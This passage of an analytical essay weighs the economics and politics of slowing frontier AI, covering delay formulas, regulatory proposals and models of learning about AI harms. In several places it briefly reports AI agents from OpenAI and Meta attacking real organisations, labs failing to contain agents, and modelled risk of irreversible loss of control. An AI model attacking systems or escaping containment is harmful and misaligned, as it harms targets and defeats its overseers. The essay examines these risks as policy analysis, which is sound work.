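So people can agree about the danger and still disagree about delay because they have a different *r* in mind. Bostrom (2003) argued for a tiny one. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If a year's delay costs a billionth of the future, the formula says that cutting a 10% risk by a single point is worth a delay of about 11 million years. (This assumes that each year costs the same.)

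That argument gives full weight to everyone who might ever live. For someone who cares mostly about people alive today, a year is a large part of the future that matters. A woman who expects to live another 40 years, and who values only the years she has with advanced AI, loses one fortieth of them by waiting a year, so her *r* is 2.5%. For the wait to be worthwhile to her, it must reduce risk by 2.3 percentage points. For a man with 15 years left, it must reduce risk by 6.4 points. Concern for people now alive can therefore support acceleration without any claim that AI is safe.

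*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) separates two reasons for this kind of impatience: a person knows that she will die and that humanity might go extinct. The paper compares a selfish individual with a family line and with a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. The selfish individual must take her own death into account even if humanity is certain to survive. The title's paradox is that acknowledging the risk of extinction can weaken the incentive to prevent it, because people who think the world may end would rather enjoy things sooner.

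The figures of 2.3 and 6.4 points are too high for most people, because a year without advanced AI is still a year of life. If AI made each year twice as good, the woman's 40 years would be worth 80 ordinary ones, and she would lose one of those by waiting a year. Her *r* would fall to 1.25% and the cut she needs to about 1.1 points. But a patient who will die this year of a disease that AI could have cured loses nearly everything by waiting. So "people now alive" don't share a single *r*. As in Jones's model, the case for speed is much stronger if AI cures diseases soon.

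A few advocates of acceleration also define catastrophe differently. They expect most future experiences and relationships to belong to digital minds, and they compare people who equate the end of humanity with the end of the world to hunter-gatherers who thought the world would end with their tribe. If digital minds could lead good lives after humans died out, the future would still have some value. But nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences, and the catastrophe would still kill the people alive today.

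*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues, on the other side, that even someone who wants humanity to settle the cosmos should go slowly, because humanity might lose one galaxy for each year of delay but could lose all of them through extinction. The paper calls for developers to reduce existential risk to a negligible level, for example below 0.001% per century. If we treat that figure as a one-time chance, then once *p* is down to 0.001%, more delay can be worthwhile only for someone whose *r* is below 0.001%. The *r* in Bostrom's argument is well below that. The woman with 40 years left would want to go ahead long before then, at the latest when the risk fell below her own *r*.

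Neither side knows *d*, which is as uncertain as the effect of safety spending in Jones's model. The formula shows only how large *d* would have to be. The formula also applies to delay. Safety work that a developer does alongside ordinary development has an *r* close to zero, so almost any reduction in risk is worth having.

### Whether standing still is safe

The calculation also assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the year. *Safe stasis* is the belief that if technology stays the same, society will too. The writer Lewis Anslow considers it a fallacy, a "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration". *Safe Stasis Fallacy* uses the anti-nuclear movement as an example. Where campaigners stopped a reactor, utilities burned more coal because people still wanted electricity, though the campaigners did not favour coal.

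Stopping AI progress would not remove the AI that already exists. People could still use today's models to spread disinformation, and companies would go on automating jobs with them, perhaps without the extra productivity that could pay for helping the workers they replace. A safety advocate can accept all this, since it doesn't show that more capable models would reduce these problems.

Delay also prolongs other dangers that advanced AI might have reduced. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as examples. He concludes that delaying superintelligent AI tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others, and to raise it otherwise. Suppose a year's delay cut the risk from AI by 2 points but left humanity exposed to a 0.5% chance of a fatal pandemic that advanced AI would have prevented.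 The net gain would be about 1.5 points, less than the 1.8 needed at an *r* of 2%. McAleese also mentions a hardware overhang, in which chips accumulate during a delay and developers can then use them all at once.

A pause can also go wrong if it comes late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of very fast AI progress in which each new model adds danger, and so does each month spent running the current one. In this scenario, a month's pause at the start lowers the running total of risk by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as the period goes on, and from about month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little later risk is left to reduce.

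The value of a pause also depends on what developers do during it. If they move their research computing power into safety work, they learn 2.16 times as fast, and the first month is worth 0.255, more than twice as much. If they put all of it into running models for customers, they learn at half the usual speed, and the pause stops being worthwhile about a month sooner. All these numbers come from one scenario, and a pause could become more valuable with time if stronger models made safety research more productive, as Bostrom argued in 2026. Still, the model is a clear reason not to assume that a developer can always stop later, once the danger is obvious.

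The safe stasis argument is a good objection to the view that a pause is free of risk. It gives no general reason to speed up, and *Safe Stasis Fallacy* itself calls the choice a "risk-risk tradeoff" that could favour either side. When applied to a late pause, the argument strengthens the case for spending on safety early.

### Rules that protect incumbents

A safety rule often costs a large company and a small one about the same amount. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, and a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%. ITIF warns that the cost of proving a system safe could keep start-ups out of the market altogether. The established company might then benefit from the rule, because its own compliance cost is small and it would face less competition.

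Thierer's example is DuMont, which tried to build a national television network in the 1950s. The Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, favoured local stations when it gave out licences, and DuMont could not get enough of them. Viewers waited about thirty years for Fox to become the fourth national network. The existing broadcasters later invoked the public interest when they lobbied for protection from cable and satellite television.

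In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar charge against the companies that wanted to coordinate a slower pace. Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that he called them "a cartel by any other name". He worries more about agreements between companies than about the cost of regulation. If the leading companies agree on how fast to improve their products, they also agree not to overtake one another.

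A legislature can avoid much of the first problem by exempting small companies. OpenAI's proposed requirements would bind only the few developers of the most capable models, and such a law would, if anything, favour start-ups. But a challenger would come under the law just as it became good enough to threaten the leaders, and it would have less money than they did. Clear rules can also help a newcomer. Eguiluz and Laukyte count legal certainty and consumer trust among the advantages of the EU's AI Act, and a start-up without a reputation may need both more than Google does. How these effects balance is an empirical question. The argument doesn't apply to what the largest companies choose to spend on their own safety work, unless they try to make their methods compulsory for everyone.

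### The objections to slowing down in 2026

Amodei's call to pace the frontier met opposition within hours. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "go ahead". In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes, he argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like, without an antitrust exemption or a new approval process. He thinks they already have good commercial reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose a developer to enormous lawsuits.

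Sacks opposes a regulator that tests models before release. In August he called this a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He expected the models to "get lined up in a queue" and American companies to fall behind China while they waited, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A queue is a real risk, but its length depends on how many testers the government hires and whether developers have to wait for a result or only submit their models.

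Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, treats AI safety as an engineering problem. At a conference in September, he said companies should move as fast as they can but hold back any product they aren't confident in, and he called the choice between speed and safety a false one (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"*). He also told the audience, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he argued that people can control AI systems because people build them. That doesn't follow, since OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. Days after the conference, Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, though only weeks before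 he had advised labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave the most practical reasons. He said that users will reject agents that ignore their instructions, that companies are liable for the harm they cause, and that trust and alignment are becoming "the most important capabilities". Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked other companies to do the same. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg also supports independent evaluators and wants labs to devote most of their computing power to serving users instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

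All three men therefore accept a good deal of safety investment, and Zuckerberg and Sacks make a version of the technical argument for it. They object to making it compulsory or coordinating it. Their alternative depends heavily on liability, which works best when victims can identify who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. A company that caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage might go bankrupt first, so it has too little reason to avoid the worst accidents. Liability also couldn't be enforced after an extinction, because no one would be alive to sue. Meta's incentives haven't prevented every failure either. In early August, Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during a test by an outside evaluator, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*.

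The three share with President Trump an objection about competition with China. Zuckerberg wrote in August that a policy that delayed American models by even a month could seriously damage US leadership, and Sacks told CBS News that China would "race ahead" if Americans paused all development (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). This argument is hard to reconcile with Sacks's advice to Amodei and Altman, because if a country can't slow down alone when its rival won't, a company has the same difficulty. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concedes that China is closing the gap but denies that excessive US regulation of AI is the reason.

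The critics also accuse the companies of self-interest. Sacks suspects "regulatory capture", shaping the rules to a company's own advantage, and Huang suggested that the labs talk about security because they have security products to sell. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. These motives are plausible, but the critics have interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires, and Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez accuses. A decision that hurts a company's competitive position is better evidence of what it believes than its motives are. Anthropic has put off its main training run by at least six weeks, which gives its rivals time to catch up. Meta's months of work on Muse are the same kind of evidence, although Zuckerberg uses them to argue that nobody needs to require such delays.

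## The case for building government capacity before writing rules

Amodei wants governments to help slow AI development, and Sacks wants them to stay out of the way. A third position is that governments don't yet understand AI well enough to regulate it, and should build that understanding before they try. Winter and Bullock (2026), both of the Institute for Law & AI, argue in *Radical Optionality* that democratic governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and spend heavily on the staff, information and legal tools they would need to regulate well later. Their colleague Mackenzie Arnold had already presented the idea as an alternative to "we don't know enough; do nothing" and "we know enough; regulate today", according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice for his talk, *Radical Optionality* (2025).

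### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock assume there is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They assume nobody can say with much confidence what such systems will do, how dangerous they will be or how best to handle them. They think a technology with civilian and military uses on that scale will inevitably need some government oversight. Finally, they assume governments take years to build the expertise to oversee it, and so can't wait until the technology exists.

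They don't defend the claim about timing, but their argument needs only a weak version of it. If AI stalls, governments will have wasted some money on staff and testing, and developers will have lost little. In a shorter article for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) asks readers to accept only "some possibility" of transformative AI within about 15 years.

### Why not leave AI alone, or restrict it now?

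Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for permissionless innovation. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But nobody wants private citizens to be free to buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might be as important militarily. Once a government realises this, it will regulate whether or not it is prepared, and an unprepared government may burden companies without making anyone safer. The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models in the summer of 2026 are an early example because, according to Saunders in *AIPolitics 21*, the government imposed them without a formal process.

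They also claim that people who want to leave AI to the market usually doubt, at least tacitly, that it will become very powerful. But Dean Ball expects some form of superintelligence in under 20 years, and he still told Robert Wiblin in an interview that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". Even so, Ball's own proposal for private regulators includes a government office to oversee them, and that office would need experts.

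Winter and Bullock reject the strong precautionary principle because it would forbid transformative AI for the foreseeable future, no matter what would be lost without it. They object less to the EU's version, which weighs the downsides of regulating against the downsides of failing to. They accept in theory that even a small chance of an infinite loss can outweigh a large finite benefit. But they doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the danger much, because authoritarian states would continue their research. AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the benefits could be as large as the losses.

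That last point doesn't settle anything, because people still have to compare the probabilities. Winter and Bullock fall back on a rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is weak evidence about extinction, because any society that can look back on it has survived every technology in it.

The objection in *Radical Optionality* to predicting dangers and legislating in advance is more convincing. The US Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost immediately. The web edition adds that the precautionary principle doesn't tell a legislator what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks.

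### What governments would build

Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would cost taxpayers money or require a few developers to share information. The last column of the table shows who they think would pay.

| Measure | What it involves | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Confidential reports to government on tests and security | About five developers, each sending an email every few months |
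| Transparency | Published safety policies | Developers, who mostly write such documents already |
| Audits | Outside checks on a developer's safety plan and its compliance | Developers, somewhat more than for reporting |
| Whistleblower protection | A ban on punishing staff who report serious dangers | Developers, through occasional frivolous lawsuits |
| Evaluation and hiring | Government testers, better pay, faster recruitment | Taxpayers |
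| Security standards | Voluntary standards for protecting models from theft | Taxpayers, and developers that choose to comply |
| Flexible definitions | An agency that updates which models a law covers | The public and start-ups, through less democratic control and certainty |

The reporting estimate comes from a rule the Biden administration proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

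Whistleblower protection matters because a dangerous release can be legal. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. If a company had released a similar model to the public without warning, it probably would not have broken any law, so an employee who reported the danger might not have been protected the way someone reporting a crime is. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees in that position.

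California's SB 1047 illustrates the case for flexible definitions. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature. Legislators can also write "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test.

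Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure. They put the British institute's funding at roughly ten times that of its US counterpart, a wider gap than in other counts. They think even Britain spends far too little. They suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", though Clark (2026) quotes a version with "an extraordinary amount" in *Import AI 456*. They think a measure would be worth its cost even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. Whether it would be depends on what it achieves if it works. To break even, a $1 billion programme, a hundred times the US testing centre's budget, would have to prevent $20 billion of damage if it worked, which is much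 less than Amodei fears from a botnet. A $100 billion programme would have to prevent $2 trillion. The argument therefore supports spending much more than now, but not an unlimited amount. Experts are also scarce, and a government that hires them may take them from companies' safety teams.

### Whose options stay open?

Arrow and Fisher wrote about preserving options for a planner who decides on everyone's behalf. People who worry about extinction want to preserve humanity's options. Winter and Bullock propose preserving governments' options, meaning the laws they could pass and the orders they could give.

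A government's options can conflict with other people's. Winter and Bullock want developers to guard their models because a government can't control how people use a model that a foreign state has stolen. The same reasoning counts against publishing a model's weights, although publication would give researchers and start-ups more freedom. A 2025 plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years would have given developers more options and states fewer. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed the plan because Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, would probably not have repealed the ban or replaced it with federal rules.

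Government capacity protects humanity's options only indirectly, by improving the chance of successfully withdrawing a harmful technology. In the earlier two-period example, deploying at once was worth 6 + 12*s*, where *s* was that chance. If better-prepared officials raised *s* from 20% to 50%, the value of deploying would rise from 8.4 to 12, while waiting would still be worth 8. This is a good reason to build capacity instead of delaying AI. But officials who can recognise a harmful model don't raise *s* unless someone has the power and the means to withdraw it.

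In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) is concerned with a wider group's options. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel favours dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", over stasis, in which someone plans and controls what happens. Toner doesn't think AI safety inherently belongs with stasis, but she sees a tendency towards it in the brief 2023 campaign to license the training of frontier models and in the common assumption that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects.

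Postrel thinks good rules let people act on their own knowledge, apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways, and make lasting commitments enforceable. She adds that good rules protect criticism and competition, and leave room for competing sets of more detailed rules. Toner finds that transparency, whistleblower protection and independent audits fit this description, so she supports many of the same policies as Winter and Bullock. She puts more weight on open models than they do, though she would accept "some precautionary friction" before a company releases a frontier model openly.

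Toner admits that dynamism doesn't help people who are dead or powerless, and that she doesn't really have solutions. Her distinction is still useful for judging how a government uses its capacity. Outsiders can dispute and act on a testing agency's results if the agency publishes them, but if it reports only to the president, only the government gains options.

### Rules that expire

A legislature can also limit how long its rules last. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a federal system that would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Old rules usually stay in force when a legislature fails to act, but under this proposal they would expire.

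ARI, however, would have the government set binding safety standards from the start for developers that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies. The regulator would have to keep the computing threshold up to date, but a developer that trained dangerous models for less than $100 million a year would still be exempt.

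The expiry clause also makes the system less reversible than it seems. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if better safety methods made it unnecessary, but never let it accept a lower safety margin than before. If the regulator set too strict a margin in the first year, developers might have to meet it for eight more years, which is a long time in AI. If Congress were deadlocked, the rules could also lapse when people needed them most.

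### Are the costs really negligible?

Winter and Bullock say their measures would have a "negligible" effect on innovation. Five developers each sending one email every three months would send only 20 a year. But a company has to run the tests and write up the results before it can send the email, so the burden is small mainly for companies that already do this. Audits cost more, and Winter and Bullock acknowledge that reporting could become onerous too. They don't measure these costs.

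When they announced the essay, Winter and Bullock conceded that "some safety measures do impose costs on innovation", and limited their claim to a class of policies that don't. This makes the claim easier to defend but less informative, since they chose the policies partly for their low burden on innovation. The claim is most plausible for hiring and whistleblower protection, which barely affect how a company builds its models.

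The measures might become more burdensome. ARI's plan also includes reporting, but it requires companies to report quarterly on how far they have automated their own research, and within four business days of any major change. Jack Clark of Anthropic agrees with all of Winter and Bullock's recommendations but doubts their claim that these powers don't lend themselves to abuse. He warns that a motivated government can make a power far more forceful than its drafters imagined.

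### Will governments use their capacity well?

Bullock concedes that libertarians may see his proposal as giving the government new power and trusting it not to invent reasons to use it. He and Winter rely mainly on elected politicians to prevent abuse, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. The Federal Trade Commission has been the main US technology regulator, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire its members at will. A reader of AI Frontiers objected that this would make it very hard to build up an expert staff. White House oversight also gives no protection if the president is the one misusing the agency.

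Winter and Bullock take this danger seriously. They think the Department of War appears to have abused emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, so they don't recommend wider emergency powers and suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

A government may also build capacity and then ignore it. In the United States, nobody has to act on the testing centre's results. Capture by industry is another risk, because the people best able to test frontier models often come from the companies that make them. A member of the reserve corps might own shares in a developer or hope to work there again. ARI would restrict such moves and regularly rotate the examiners. Any version of Winter and Bullock's plan would need these precautions.

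### If danger arrives first

The sooner transformative AI arrives, the more governments need this capacity and the less time they have to build it. Suppose an agency takes three years to become competent, and Congress takes another year to pass a law once the agency finds a danger. An agency that started in 2026 could find the danger in 2029, but no law about it would be in force until 2030. An if-then rule that Congress had passed in advance would save that last year. Neither approach would be in time for the botnet that Amodei fears within a year.

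OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute have already announced serious failures to contain AI agents. LawAI (2026), the two authors' institute, co-hosted a discussion in August after these announcements. Bullock presents the AI Security Institute, a government body, as a success, so even a government with expert staff can lose control of an AI agent.

Another reader of AI Frontiers complained that every measure in Bullock's article helps people respond to a harm only after it has happened, though the full plan also includes testing models before release. The reader wanted AI systems designed so that unsafe actions are impossible, but nobody knows how to guarantee that for today's most capable models. A third reader worried about harms too small to trigger a response, such as software that ranks a job applicant 47th instead of 12th. Nobody sues over one ranking, even if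 the same error affects a million people. Government experts could look for such patterns, but Winter and Bullock's plan concentrates on frontier models and large dangers.

For sudden dangers, ARI proposes an emergency power that Winter and Bullock leave out. Senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or recall the model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This limits abuse better than an open-ended power would, but it works only if the government already employs people who can produce such evidence in three days.

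## Whether danger is learned by waiting or by use

Officials who have three days to convince a court that a model is dangerous must already know a lot about it. Supporters of a slower pace expect researchers to gain that knowledge during the delay. Supporters of permissionless innovation expect the dangers to appear in use, where someone can deal with them. This is partly a disagreement about facts. A delay helps people learn about dangers that researchers can find without releasing the technology, but it mostly postpones learning about those that appear only in use.

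In the two-period example, waiting is better than deploying immediately only if the chance of learning the truth without using the technology, *q*, is above three quarters. If people can learn the truth only by using the technology, *q* is zero and waiting has no value.

But a limited trial can be enough to learn from use. Suppose a trial with 5% of users shows whether the technology is safe, and those users can't give it up afterwards. The trial yields 0.5 in period one. In period two, everyone uses the technology if it is safe, which adds 8 on average. If it is harmful, the 5% suffer a loss of 3, or 0.6 on average. The total is 0.5 + 8 − 0.6 = 7.9, almost as much as the 8 that waiting was worth when everyone was sure to learn the truth.

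### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which waiting is enough to learn whether a new technology is dangerous. The economy has many sectors, such as education, banking and healthcare, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability *μ*, the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the harm, which Acemoglu and Lensman call the disaster, begins at an unknown date. Every sector using the new technology then suffers damage, and some can't switch back to the old one.

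As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. If a coming disaster has a chance *λ* of striking in any given year, the belief falls at the rate

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

The odds of disaster shrink by a fraction *λ* each year. Acemoglu and Lensman set *λ* at 5%, so if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. They start from a 20% chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms as well.

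A sector should switch when this year's gain is larger than the expected loss. Let *O* be what the sector produces with the old technology and *N* what it produces with the new one. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1) × *N* / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, *μλ* is the chance that the disaster strikes this year, and *η* is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. The bracket is a stuck sector's yearly loss, which is the old technology's output plus damage of *δ* times the new technology's output, where *δ* is at least 1. Dividing by *ρ* − *g* gives the present value of this loss, which grows at rate *g* forever and is discounted at rate *ρ*.

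In their illustration, people discount the future at 4% a year, the old technology improves by 2% a year, half the sectors get stuck, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Putting these numbers into the condition gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched.

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | Sectors using a technology that improves 2.6% a year | Sectors using one that improves 3.8% a year |
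|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they risk. Sectors that risk the least damage switch first, and the others follow as the chance of disaster falls. Acemoglu and Lensman put full adoption at about 40 years for the slower-improving technology and almost 60 for the faster-improving one.

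People take longer to adopt the better technology because its damage also grows faster. A more capable system does more harm when misused. At a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage, and at 3.8% growth the multiple is 500. The benefits also extend further into the future, so losing a few early years of them matters less. In the first decades the effect can reverse, as it does in year 20, because the faster-growing technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

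The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5% instead of 4%, the two multiples would be 42 and 83, so the faster technology's damage would count twice as much as the slower one's, not seven times as much. The result also requires large damages. If a sector's damage is smaller than its output from the new technology, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. But when nobody knows how large the damages are, even a small chance of large ones makes the best delay longer.

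Without regulation, companies would adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might adopt AI early when it ought to adopt it late. Taxing every sector at the same rate would delay adoption without changing the order. Banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date would change the order, which is why Acemoglu and Lensman see some merit in the EU's separate treatment of high-risk uses.

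All of this depends on the model's assumption that people learn about the dangers of a new technology at the same speed whether every sector uses it or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. The assumption suits some dangers much better than others. Their own example of a use that might be impossible to reverse is ChatGPT in secondary schools, and it is hard to see how anyone would discover its effect on students' learning if no school used it. They acknowledge that people might learn something from early adoption, and leave the question to later work.

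### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2024), models how society discovers AI's harms. The chance of discovering a harm in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Society learns nothing if nobody uses AI, and learns the truth for certain if everyone does.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 30 in each. If people cannot learn whether it is harmful, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below one third. Now suppose they learn this by using AI in the first period and can then withdraw. If everyone adopts at a 40% chance of harm, they lose 2 on average in the first period (10 − 12). They continue only if AI has proved safe, which adds 6 on average (60% of 10), so they gain 4 overall.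 As long as the chance of harm is below 50%, people should therefore try AI even if they expect a loss in the first period, because what they learn is worth more than that loss.

This conclusion weakens if adoption is permanent. Gans calls someone an optimist if they would adopt AI with no prospect of learning more about its danger, and a pessimist if they wouldn't. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes what each should do in the first period.

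| | People can reverse adoption | People can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| They learn by use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists faster |
| They learn in a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

With the same benefit and damage as before, an optimist who puts the chance of harm at 25% should adopt AI in three quarters of the economy at first instead of all of it. A mild pessimist at 35% should adopt it in just under half instead of none. (Both shares follow from the model's payoffs, though some of the formulas printed in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebraic slips.)

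So Gans reverses Acemoglu and Lensman's advice when people can withdraw AI, but only partly when they can't. An optimist facing a permanent choice should hold back under either view of learning. Many people at AI companies describe themselves in roughly this position, because they expect AI to be good on balance but fear a small chance of permanent disaster.

Gans also finds that learning by use is less valuable when people have prepared for the harm. If better computer security halves the damage from AI-assisted attacks, there is less reason to rush AI into use to find out whether the attacks will come. Safety investment that limits damage can therefore replace some of the learning.

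### How much a small release teaches

In the two-period example, the value of a small trial depends on how much it reveals. The 5% trial was worth 7.9 because it revealed for certain whether the technology was harmful. Under Gans's assumption, a trial with 5% of users would have only a 5% chance of revealing a harm. The best choice would then be to deploy to about 92% of users at once, for an average of 6.08, barely more than the 6 from deploying to everyone.

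Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for both possibilities. In their model, a release to *κ* users is certain to produce useful information, and a smaller release to *n* users produces it with probability (*n*/*κ*)^*α*, where *α* is between 0 and 1. If *α* is one half, a release to 1% of *κ* has a 10% chance of being informative, and a release to 25% has a 50% chance. If *α* is close to zero, a handful of users is enough. If *κ* is the whole population, only a full release is sure to work. Nobody has measured *κ* or *α* for an AI system, and both probably differ from one danger to another.

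Guerreiro and his co-authors want a regulator to decide in two stages. It would first either allow a full release or require a limited one. After a limited release, it would either approve the system for everyone or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax because developers are likely to be more optimistic than the public, and a regulator can't set the right tax without knowing how optimistic the developers are. Their example of a limited release is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 to learn about the risks of its Claude Mythos model before releasing it more widely. They write that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would hold a model back for that reason.

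Even an informative limited release leaves some doubt because, as Guerreiro and colleagues point out, the early effects of AI may differ from the later ones. A few selected organisations can learn a lot about a model that finds security flaws, but their experience can't show how millions of less careful users would behave.

### How learning can make things worse

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that some learning is not necessarily better than none when the company doing the learning takes risks more readily than the public would.

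Suppose a company develops a technology in stages and needs more confidence at each one because the stakes rise. It will enter stage two if it puts the chance of disaster below 20%, and stage three only if the chance is below 15%. It starts at 18%. If it learned nothing, it would stop after stage two. But after some months without an accident, its estimate drops to 14%, so it goes on to stage three. The public would have wanted the chance to be below 5% first, so it is worse off because the company learned, even though what the company learned is true.

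Koh and Sanguanmoo call this pattern weak optimism. They expect it wherever the harm would be sudden and extreme, as in a pandemic or an AI catastrophe, because there is little to notice beforehand and each month without an incident is reassuring. They contrast it with Sam Altman's view that companies make AI safe by releasing it in small steps and learning from what happens. Gradual release helps when it turns up small problems, but it helps much less when the first problem might be fatal.

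Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a limit on how far a company may go, which the regulator raises or lowers as it learns more. The limit could apply to research or to the number of users. Below the limit, the company pays no extra tax for going further, so bad news gives it as much reason to stop as before. At the limit, it has to stop even if it feels confident. They prove that no other policy guarantees the public a better outcome in the worst case, meaning the most unfortunate way a company might learn. They don't think policymakers should always adopt this demanding standard, but they think it suits risky technologies because the worst case is both natural and very bad.

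Their argument supports a firm limit more than a long delay. A regulator that learns nothing has no reason to raise the limit, so this policy also depends on the government expertise that Winter and Bullock want to build.

### What a pause in development teaches

The models discussed so far are mostly about when people should use a technology. A developer that pauses training can keep its current AI systems in use and study them before building stronger ones, so it can learn from both use and research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* puts a value on each month of such a pause.

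The paper's scenario begins once AI can fully automate software engineering. If development proceeds at full speed, AI outdoes top human experts at nearly every intellectual task 18 months later, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control along the way. The paper measures risk as cumulative hazard, *H*, which corresponds to a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% chance is a hazard of 1.386.

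A one-month pause saves a hazard of roughly

*m* × *A* − *w*.

Here *m* is the fraction of all later hazard that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard from running the current model for another month. At the start, the formula gives 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or the 0.117 mentioned earlier. By the same formulas, the month lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

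A late pause does harm because *A* has shrunk by then and *w* has grown. About three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, and the formula turns negative at month 15.9. If the developer moves its research computing power into safety work, the first month lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 68%, and a pause is worthwhile until month 16.7. If the developer instead uses all its computing power to serve customers, a pause is worthwhile only until month 14.8. What the developer does during the pause greatly affects its value at the start, but changes the last useful date by less than two months.

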